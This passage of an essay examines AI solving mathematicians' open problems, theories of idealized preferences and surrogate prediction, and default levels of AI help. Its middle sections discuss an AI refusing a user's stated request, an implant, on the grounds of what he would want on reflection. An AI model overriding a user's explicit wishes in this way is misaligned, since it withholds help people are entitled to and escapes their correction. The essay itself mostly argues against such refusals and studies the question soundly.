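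Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. The theorem says that, for any power above the second, two positive whole numbers raised to that power never add up to a third one raised to it. He began with cubes and looked at the gaps between them, then at the gaps between the gaps:

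| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that taking repeated differences between successive *n*th powers always ends in a row of the same number, *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This got him no closer to Fermat, but it helped him understand the subject much better when teachers later covered it.

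Gowers doubts that solving problems is only a means to an end, so he did not sign. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems because they help with that. He thinks having both has been good for the field, and he did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

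His objection bears on who should decide, because the two kinds of mathematician lost different things in November. Those who wanted to understand the Riemann hypothesis still have 17 million lines to make sense of, while those who wanted to solve it have nothing left to do. If the community's members want different things from difficulty, a declaration on behalf of "the mathematical community" will represent some of them better than others.

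Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite, and says that nobody mourns the loss of that challenge. The comparison is only partly fair, because most sailors just wanted to know where they were and would gladly have skipped the calculation, whereas many mathematicians want to find proofs themselves. But that wish does not obviously give them a right to stop others from finding a proof first.

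In the other reply, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, and asks why universities then hire people by counting their papers. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His argument weakens the medallists' complaint against the companies, though it doesn't make their view of mathematics wrong.

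In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether solving famous problems would leave mathematics with nothing to do. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "checklist model", on which progress means proving the items on a list that people drew up fairly recently, with a "generative encounter model", on which mathematics is never finished and its direction depends partly on what people want from it. Calegari similarly argues that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures in number theory, would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry.

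There will always be more problems, but good ones may run short. Tao (2026) compared this to a country that lacks drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. A useful problem is hard enough to need a new idea without being hopeless, and its solution helps people understand other things. In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. Mathematicians therefore still have hard problems, but they have lost much of their ability to tell which ones are worth a student's next four years.

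### What early-career mathematicians said

Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about this. They had planned the questionnaire for their own department, but it spread, and 268 people at nearly sixty institutions answered. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports the main results, released on 29 October. About 70 per cent had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9 per cent more likely. Seventy-seven per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 per cent more. If an AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

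Almost all respondents answered before the October release, so later answers might have been gloomier. But the questionnaire spread from person to person, so it probably reached worried people first, and people may not follow through on plans they report in a bad month.

DeepTech also reports that more than half of the survey respondents who used AI for research disliked using it, yet more than 60 per cent paid for a subscription themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents, some 45 people, paid $200 a month out of modest stipends, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. These respondents resemble the students who kept TikTok because everyone else had it.

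It is less clear how much of their unhappiness comes from losing difficulty. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought AI would make it harder for them to get a permanent post. Someone who has trained for ten years and may not find a job has reason to be unhappy, whatever they think about the value of difficulty. In Bostrom's solved world, nobody would need the post. Some of these people might then happily do mathematics all day, as people play chess, while others might find that they had mostly wanted to be first. The survey can't distinguish between these two groups, so it is poor evidence of how people would feel if AI removed difficulty from their lives but left their income and standing alone.

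### Why abstaining does not keep a problem open

The simplest remedy is to let each mathematician decide whether to use AI. Those who refuse, whom some now call "AI vegans", keep the effort of their own work and need nobody's permission. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to change the profession greatly but want the profession to respect those who abstain.

A public pledge makes that choice easier to keep and lets abstainers find one another. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), announced the day after the medallists' declaration, asks members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. Members may also promise to abstain from AI in "core mathematical activities". Those who don't make this third promise may still use AI to look for a proof. Anyone can join, and working groups are drafting policies on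 teaching, hiring and journals. The association's authority over its members is easy to defend because it binds only people who sign up.

Neither remedy keeps a problem open, because one person with a model can publish a solution and close it for everyone. Suppose six groups are each using AI on a problem, and each has an even chance of solving it this year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays open all year is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If one group abstains, the chance rises to about 3 per cent, and if five abstain it is still only 50 per cent. Mathematicians who would never have used AI on the problem change nothing by promising not to, so the sign-up sheet that saved the imaginary orchestra would not help here.

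Hiding the problem might work better, but it has serious drawbacks. Tao (2026) observed that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has developed. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which would undo centuries of open science. A few people might protect their own problems this way but keep them from students who need to hear about them.

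A problem can still be useful after its solution is published. Gowers started on the case of cubes at eleven, more than two hundred years after Euler had settled it. He didn't know that, and he learned just as much as he would have from an unsolved problem. A student who avoids the published proof can still get the training. But the chance to be the first to solve the problem is gone, and young researchers' careers have depended on such chances.

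Mathematics differs from most of life because once a problem is solved, nobody else can be the first to solve it. One person's bread doesn't stop a neighbour from baking, and if someone learns the cello through an implant, scales are still as hard for everyone else, though they may find it harder to care about them. The case is therefore strong evidence that individual choice fails for discoveries, but much weaker evidence that it would fail for cooking, gardening or music.

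### Changing what earns credit

Mathematicians control whom they hire and what they praise. Calegari thinks they should focus on these, because they have far more influence over them than over "trillion-dollar companies". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems used to bring. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, and less on papers alone. Tao (2026) suggested that AI companies should compete to announce new insights instead of solutions.

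These proposals fit MacIntyre's view that practitioners should set the standards of a practice, and they work even if companies ignore them. In an oral examination, the candidate has to understand the argument himself, even when the proof is already published. A hiring committee can insist on such an examination, much as a chess federation can ban engines during a game.

The drawback is that the field would be keeping a different difficulty from the one many of its members loved. A problem-solver at the far end of Gowers's spectrum may not want to write explanations. People may not stay better than AI at explaining mathematics for long, either. If AI overtakes them, committees will have to reward people for being able to explain mathematics, whether or not anyone needs their explanations. That would make the field more like a sport, and the public might wonder why it was paying for mathematics.

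Restraint by the companies would go further, because only they could keep a problem open for everyone. The medallists write that the outcome depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". But a company that holds back alone mostly lets its rivals take the credit. It would also have to decide whether to let customers use its models on open problems. Tao notes in his slides that, increasingly often, the person who prompts a model to solve one needs no special expertise. To keep problems open, the companies would have to agree to make their models refuse such requests. The models would then have to recognise open problems, and they would refuse to help an engineer whose practical question happened to be unsolved.

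Companies could take smaller steps without refusing anyone, such as writing up their results properly and crediting the people whose ideas they used. They could also publish their failures. Tao complains that companies keep these secret, so mathematicians can't tell which problems AI still can't solve. A list of failed attempts would show students where their effort was still likely to be productive, though it would also show rival companies which problems to target.

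### People outside mathematics

All these remedies leave the decision to mathematicians and, at most, the companies. But other people use mathematics and help to pay for it. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a report by the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, which expects AI to bring new uses of mathematics "across science, industry and society". If a theorem would help someone design a safer aircraft, mathematicians' wish to find it slowly is a poor reason to make passengers wait.

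In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) replies that outsiders can't simply take the answers and leave the understanding to others, because people who lack understanding often can't work out what they need to ask. Usefulness and understanding therefore go together. If he is right, outsiders have an interest in keeping some mathematicians well trained. But the need for enough experts would not justify withholding a useful theorem from everyone so that more people could enjoy looking for it. The conflict is mild for many famous problems anyway, as with the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers used for generations without waiting for the proof.

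The difficulty of mathematics has also driven people out of it. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who could follow the ideas but needed much longer than the best in the class, and almost all of them gave up on research. The community that now objects to losing its difficulties consists largely of people who never felt too slow or who overcame the feeling. If they voted on how hard mathematics should be, the vote would leave out many people who had found it too hard. Even a November poll on AI in mathematics was open only to people who had published a journal article in the past five years, which, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out, excludes recent graduates whose first paper is still with a journal.

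Mathematicians have a good claim to decide how they train students, whom they hire and what they honour, but a weak claim to decide whether the rest of the world may know that a theorem is true. The AI companies have no better claim, because they chose which problems to work on and when to announce the answers largely to show what their models could do, and neither mathematicians nor the public had asked them to.

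## Whether anyone can know what a person would want on reflection

An AI that knew what mathematicians and the public would want on reflection might have settled the dispute over open problems without anybody's declaration. But there may be no single answer for it to find. Gowers's two kinds of mathematician might still disagree after any amount of reflection, and the same mathematician might end up as either kind, depending on whom he talked to first. Even if there is an answer, the AI would have to get it right, and being right would have to entitle it to act.

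### The cellist's possible selves

Many philosophers, including Railton, tie a person's good to what they would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the appeal of this view by comparing full information to a careful ice-cream tasting. The tester has people cleanse their palates between flavours and varies the order, so that each spoonful gives them an accurate idea of the flavour. Full information would likewise give people an accurate idea of their options in larger choices.

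The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that choosing a life, unlike eating liquorice ice cream, gives a person new tastes, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. To appreciate both ten years of practice and the implant, the cellist's ideal adviser would need the patience that such years produce and also the tastes of a man who never had to wait. Rosati thinks an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have no character of his own from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that she has shown only that such a person is hard to imagine. Her arguments also leave room for an adviser who knows exactly as much as the actual person is capable of knowing.

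Sobel had raised related problems in 1994, and crazy88 and a co-author describe them. The cellist's outlook changes over time, so an adviser extrapolated from him today may disagree with one extrapolated from him next spring. To compare lives fairly, an adviser might have to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at once, which could distort his judgement or drive him mad. An adviser used to perfection might also think the actual cellist so limited that he would be better off dead.

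In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky attributes this last verdict to the human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current situation, and to feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser without this tendency would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. To handle disagreement among advisers, both Yudkowsky and crazy88 like Bostrom's suggestion of a parliament in which many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade. But someone has to choose its members, and if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing at random might produce what crazy88 calls "a vote by the mad".

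How the adviser learns the facts matters too. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person's rational desires are those that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, which move people differently. An AI could show the cellist his next ten years as a diary of sore fingers, a graph of his progress, or a pair of recordings made ten years apart. Each would be accurate, but he might want something different after each, and the facts don't determine which one he should see.

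In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist might reasonably call this brainwashing, but afterward he would think the novel had opened his eyes. Choosing whether to include the novel in his reflection seems to require favoring one of these judgments over the other. Even if he read everything, his conclusions might depend on the order in which he read it.

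Letting the ideal self approve the procedure that produced it does not help, because a procedure that turned someone into a paperclip maximizer could also make him regard the change as enlightenment. Carlsmith calls such self-ratification "too cheap." The actual cellist could choose the procedure instead, but he may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about the implant, or he may pick a way of reflecting that excludes facts he would rather not know.

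### Where the possible selves agree

A person's possible selves might disagree about a lot and still agree that some things would be mistakes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he thinks that is enough reason not to do it. He suggests that partial agreement like this may be all anyone needs.

Suppose an AI works through the cellist's reflections in a hundred different orders. In all hundred he wants to keep the use of his hands, and in 55 he wants the AI to refuse him the implant. The AI could act with some confidence on his wish to keep the use of his hands. Acting on his wish to be refused the implant would be little better than tossing a coin, and a more powerful computer would not help, because the other 45 results are not errors.

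Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reaches a similar compromise. He gives up fully ideal preferences as untenable but defends those that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if these are incomplete and partly inconsistent. There is probably a fact about what the cellist would want if he learned that the implant would freeze his style, but there may be no fact about what he would want if he were wiser than anyone has ever been.

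Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain why in terms he understands. He doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he wonders whether there is an answer. One reader suggested idealizing a person in small steps, with each version approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable. The reader admitted that even small steps require choosing which of the person's conflicting desires to favour.

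### How well people predict one another

Medicine offers some evidence on how accurately people can judge what someone else would want. When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, most American states have doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose as the patient would have. There is often no medically best option, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out, so the choice depends heavily on how the patient would weigh the risks.

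*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies of surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 responses, surrogates were correct about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

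Surrogates' accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists one study in which accuracy ranged from 17 to 97 per cent, depending on the scenario. It also lists studies in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient's views, although the review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no such benefit.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based only on the patient's prognosis. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The scenarios that allowed a comparison with surrogates were probably easier than average. In those, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, 78.4 per cent.

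An AI can score well at predicting people's wishes by knowing what most people want. In one American survey, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who always predicted "no" would be right three times out of four, but wrong about everyone who differed from the majority. This is a problem when deciding how much difficulty to preserve, because people differ widely in how much suits them, and the AI was supposed to do better than a vote by noticing those differences.

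Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined predictor in 2014, which would use facts such as a patient's age, religion and education. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose training a language model on what the patient has written or said. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that a personalized predictor is unnecessary where there is good evidence of the patient's wishes and unhelpful where there isn't. The objection has less force against an AI that had listened to the cellist for years, since it might notice patterns that nobody else had noticed.

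Studies outside medicine have had mixed results on how much personal data helps. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched 69 per cent of their answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own answers, so the model did 85 per cent as well as they did. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with "digital twins", models given each person's answers to earlier questions. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of exactly what a given person would say. Models have improved a good deal since then, and newer twins may be much better.

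### An answer that does not exist yet

Researchers can score all these predictions by comparing them with the person's actual answers. But a model that predicts the cellist's present answers perfectly will also reproduce his ignorance, his impatience and the effects of a bad evening, which idealizing was meant to remove. To judge what he would want after ten more years among musicians, the AI has to predict an answer he has not given and may never give.

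People's wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. A model could predict exactly what a healthy man says about life in a wheelchair and still be wrong about what he would want once he was in one.

Predictions of what people would think on reflection can sometimes be checked. Before a forum like the one on AI agents in November 2025, an AI could predict what each participant would think at the end and seal its predictions until afterwards. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that it can predict the effect of several hours of briefing and discussion. They would be weak evidence about the effect of ten years of reflection, and no evidence about versions of a person that no human could become.

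Even an accurate AI could wrongly refuse many people. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an implant, and 100 of them would, on reflection, want to be refused. If the AI judges each group correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would rightly refuse 90 of those 100 and wrongly refuse 90 of the other 900, so half of its refusals would be wrong.

| | AI refuses | AI agrees |
|---|---|---|
| **100 who would want a refusal** | 90 | 10 |
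| **900 who would want the implant** | 90 | 810 |

Half of its refusals are mistakes, and it makes 100 mistakes in all, the same number as if it had given everyone the implant. With the surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy, it would refuse 68 people rightly and 288 wrongly. The refusals could still be worthwhile if wrongly giving an implant did much more harm than wrongly withholding one, which is more plausible for a short delay than for a lasting refusal.

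### Consent that nobody gave

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides the doctor's problem into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Even an AI that was never wrong would settle only the factual question.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) made a similar point in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would have sold it for $100 if offered that much. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

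The seller in this example would have agreed when he knew less, whereas the idealized cellist knows more. But the idealized cellist's agreement isn't the actual cellist's agreement either. If the AI tells the cellist that he would accept its refusal on reflection, it gives him a reason to think the refusal is good for him. The reason may be excellent, but he still hasn't consented, and the AI's case for refusing is an ordinary case for paternalism.

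In emergencies, surgeons operate on unconscious strangers, and most people think they may do so because the patient would agree. This seems to be a counterexample, since hypothetical consent appears to replace real consent. But surgeons rely on it only because they can't ask and can't wait, and an actual refusal overrides it. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. He probably saved her life, but the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages against him.

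The cellist is awake, nobody will die if the AI waits, and he has said what he wants, so his request is more like the woman's card than a stranger's silence. His case is closer to an emergency if he has never heard of the implant, because asking him about it would reveal it. Even then, the AI could have asked him years earlier, without naming any skill, how much he wanted to hear about ways of avoiding effort. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) makes a related argument for medical tools that help people choose over ones that infer their choices.

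People who welcome an accurate prediction may still want to make the decision themselves. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using such predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how the decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care.

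Carlsmith would let the cellist overrule even a perfect prediction of what they would want on reflection. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset to think that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He said that what the friend would become under certain conditions was just another fact, and that the friend could choose how to respond to it.

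### Why friends should stop where an AI might not

Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should defer to someone who has heard the friend's argument and still disagrees, though he makes exceptions, such as for parents with their children. He doesn't hold an AI to this limit, because an AI might predict better and meddle less than a human would.

But Yudkowsky also says he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. That remark is about what other people have reason to believe, and it applies to AI as well. Tests can show that an AI predicts well over short distances, where an explanation would usually persuade the person anyway. Over long distances, where the exemption would matter, nobody can test the predictions in time, so users would have to trust that they are accurate.

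The cellist can't tell from the refusal whether the AI understood what he would want on reflection. An AI that had understood him perfectly would decline to give him the implant, but so would one that had misjudged him, one whose maker sold cello lessons, and one that had broken down. If the AI gives no explanation, all he sees in each case is that he still has to practise. His wife sees no more than he does, and the town council can't investigate a refusal it hasn't heard about.

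### Endorsement that the AI produces

Waiting to see whether he comes to agree is not a reliable check either. Gratitude and regret are ordinarily unreliable, and here the AI also controls much of what decides whether its prediction comes true. Suppose it predicts that at sixty he will be glad it refused him the implant. It then refuses, finds him teachers who love slow work, and recommends interviews with elderly virtuosos. At sixty he is glad, as predicted. But an AI that had given him the implant and introduced him to people who admire such implants might have predicted his gratitude just as correctly.

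*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a feedback loop between a powerful AI and human values. One reader replied that people could design a utopia for dogs, and that the dogs probably wouldn't complain. Another warned against confusing what someone "would not complain about after the fact" with what they "would willingly choose".

Yudkowsky's comment on Sobel suggests a partial remedy. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an "absolutely great idea", but he doesn't want an AI to count that prediction as a reason to give him any. He would rather have it judge the future experience, including the new desires that would come with it, by his current values. By this standard, an AI could not justify the implant by saying that it would make the cellist like implants. Nor could it justify refusing by saying that ten years of refusal would make the cellist patient,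 unless he already wished to be more patient. The standard makes it much harder to justify a choice by the approval that the choice itself would produce, but it also gives no weight to values that a person would come to hold for good reasons and can't yet appreciate.

### Refusals that someone can check

An AI could still withhold help based on a person's idealized preferences in a way that others could check, but it would have to give its reasons. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an ideal self should not give advice unless the actual person, or someone that person has good reason to trust, could in principle see the justification. Without that, he writes, advice "becomes an imposition". He imagines a man whose fully informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require him to accept. The actual man would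 be unreasonable to convert merely because his better-informed self wanted him to. Similarly, if the AI can't explain its refusal to the cellist, it should at least be able to explain it to his teacher.

The distance between what the cellist wants now and what he would want on reflection would also have to be short. An explanation would then usually be enough to change his mind, so there would be few refusals to defend. Most of them would come on bad evenings when he won't listen to anything, and the AI could then postpone the operation until he will. If he has listened and still wants the implant, the AI's prediction that he would eventually change his mind should not be enough to justify refusing.

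A person the AI refuses to help would need a way to appeal to someone independent of both the AI and its maker. If other AIs offer the same help, he can ask one of them. If only one AI offers it, whoever hears the appeal must be able to make that AI help.

Later review would catch mistakes that no single appeal reveals. When the AI refuses to help, it could record whether it expects the person to agree with the refusal in a year, and outside reviewers could compare these predictions with what people actually say. The reviewers should also ask people who received the help, since people who were refused it may have grown attached to doing without it. If the AI expected nine in ten people to agree with its refusals and only six did, it should lose the power to refuse.

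These conditions are hardest to meet when the AI says nothing about an implant the cellist has never heard of, because it can't explain its reasons to him without revealing that the implant exists. It could explain them to someone he had named in advance, much as patients name surrogates. His wife would be the obvious choice, but she hears him play the same eight bars forty times a night, so she may have her own reasons for wanting him to get the implant.

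## Default settings when an AI must offer some level of help

An AI that can't tell what the cellist would want on reflection still has to respond when he asks how to finger a difficult passage. It could give him the fingering, offer a hint, or ask what he has tried. It could also ask how much help he wants, but then it has to choose which options to list, and he has to answer a question before he gets any help. Whatever it does first is a default, because he didn't choose it.

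### Steering that nobody can avoid

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make them best off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but this is often impossible because their choices depend on the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the food for the customers' good. They call this approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to opt out. By the same reasoning, a company that thinks learners do better with hints may set its AI to give hints by default, as long as learners can easily ask for the answer.

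Critics accept that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005), the law professor Gregory Mitchell replied that a planner who cares about liberty could try to make people less susceptible to how the food is arranged, instead of using the arrangement to improve their welfare. A critic in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, complains that the new paternalists regularly present paternalism as inevitable.

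Nobody is entitled to aim at an effect just because it is unavoidable. A shopkeeper's tone of voice always influences what customers buy, but he may still be wrong to practise a tone that makes them buy more. The cafeteria director still has a practical problem, because even arranging the dishes alphabetically will make some customers fatter, and she now knows it. Ignoring the effect isn't obviously more respectful than thinking about it. But the critics are right that steering needs a justification of its own. Somebody has to choose a setting because none is neutral, but that is no reason for the company that built the AI to make the choice.

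Much therefore depends on the freedom to opt out, which is harder to guarantee with an AI than in a cafeteria. The cellist can ask for a fingering instead of a hint, but he can't ask about an implant he has never heard of if the AI doesn't mention it. Opting out may also become harder with time. After a year of full help, a person may find working alone much harder than it used to be, while skipping the fruit today doesn't make it harder to take tomorrow.

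### How many people never switch

Sunstein and Thaler report a case from two American states that shows how much a default can matter. New Jersey drivers got cheap insurance with no right to sue unless they paid extra for that right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right to sue, at a higher premium, unless they gave it up. About 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers bought the right, and 75 per cent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. If drivers in the two states wanted much the same things, 20 per cent would have had the right under either rule, 25 per cent would have gone without it under either, and the other 55 per cent would have kept whichever default they were given.

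Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found a similar pattern in 2001 in an American company's retirement savings plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49 per cent joined at first, compared with 86 per cent when the company enrolled them unless they objected.

Suppose 100 people use an AI. Thirty insist on full help, 20 insist on less, and 50 keep whatever the default is.

| Out of 100 people | Have it under either default | Go without it under either default | Keep the default |
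|---|---|---|---|
| **Right to sue** | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| **Savings plan** | 49 | 14 | 37 |
| **Full help from an AI (invented)** | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If an AI starts 100 people with full help, 80 keep it, but if it starts them with hints, only 30 switch to full help. A company could truthfully report that four-fifths of its users have full help or that most work from hints, although their preferences are the same in both cases. Whoever picks the starting point decides for the 50 people who keep whichever setting they are given. Some of them may have no preference, while others may have one but never find the menu, so an AI can't tell what they want from their failure to switch.

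A default can also draw people away from levels they would have chosen. The company that Madrian and Shea studied automatically enrolled employees at a savings rate of 3 per cent of pay. Fewer than 1 per cent of employees hired earlier had chosen that rate, but a majority of those enrolled automatically kept it. An AI that started everyone on moderate hints might likewise leave some users with more difficulty than they would have chosen and others with less.

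The invented figure of 50 is high. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, 10 unclear and two clearly negative. Defaults had larger effects on what people bought and probably smaller effects on environmental choices.

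Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and a default is one kind. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that studies of failed nudges were much less likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and they judged the evidence for that group inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also put the corrected average near zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later summary of 14 such reviews that does the same.

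Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) think the average effect of nudges is meaningless, with or without the correction for publication bias, because it combines such different studies. In *Meaningless Means #1*, they point to one study that found cafeteria customers ate more when served larger portions of pasta, and another that sent teenagers text messages about going to bed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected average is near zero because the statistical models assume a symmetrical spread of effects, with about as many nudges backfiring as working. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot.

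This dispute gives little reason to doubt the jump in enrolment that Madrian and Shea found, since researchers found similar jumps at other companies. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who studied only defaults, found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated their average, although their test is unreliable when results vary this much. But a company would have to test whether a default for AI help works as well as one for savings.

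### Effort, advice and the point of comparison

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons why people keep a default. Switching takes effort. People may read the default as advice from whoever set it. They may also treat it as what they already have, so leaving it feels like a loss.

Two trained raters compared these reasons by judging how strongly each one operated in each study. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo, while ease of switching made no clear difference. The ratings were rough, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary the difficulty of switching. Chile once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box, but later required a notarised statement.

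Switching an AI from hints to full help takes a tap or a few words and saves the user work from then on, whereas switching the other way adds work. The 50 people in the example might therefore all keep full help if it were the default, but not all keep hints. If 15 of them switched from hints to full help after a bad evening, a default of hints would leave 45 of the hundred with full help and 55 with less.

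If an AI gives hints by default, a learner may take this as advice that hints are better for him. If it gives answers by default, he may conclude that there is nothing wrong with taking them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, so a company's default would have less influence on users who suspected the company of self-interest.

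What people treat as normal also affects which choice they have to justify. Asking for the answer feels like giving up when hints are normal, but when answers are normal, the cellist needs a reason to ask for hints, just as he needed one to refuse the implant.

### Why the effect on savings shrank

A default that most people accept at first may still change little in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American companies that began automatically enrolling employees, raising their savings rates, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Earlier methods, based on employees' first year, would have put the average gain in savings at 2.6 per cent of income, but when Choi and colleagues tracked savings for longer, the gain was 0.6 per cent.

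They give four main reasons. People who had not been enrolled automatically often raised their savings later anyway. Many employees refused the automatic increases, and in a larger sample of 21 plans only 43 per cent accepted the first one. Others left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions. People who left also withdrew 42 per cent of their account balances as cash. Nine companies are a small sample, but Choi and colleagues point to similar losses in much larger groups of savers.

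Defaults for AI help could lose much of their effect in similar ways. A student whose AI starts with hints can open another company's AI, just as an employee can save through one account and withdraw the money later. A learner who starts with full answers may switch to hints as an exam approaches. AI users can also leave the default with every request, while new employees deal with their savings rate only occasionally. The example of the hundred users therefore probably describes their first week better than their tenth year, unless a year of full help has left some of them unable to manage with less.

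### What companies have chosen

AI companies already set defaults for how much help their products give. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the mode asks questions, explains ideas step by step and checks understanding rather than only giving an answer. It is available on every plan but off by default, and users can remove it with a keystroke. The guarded tutor that protected Turkish pupils' exam results gave similar hints, but the pupils couldn't switch it off. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported that parents and schools couldn't lock study mode on at launch.

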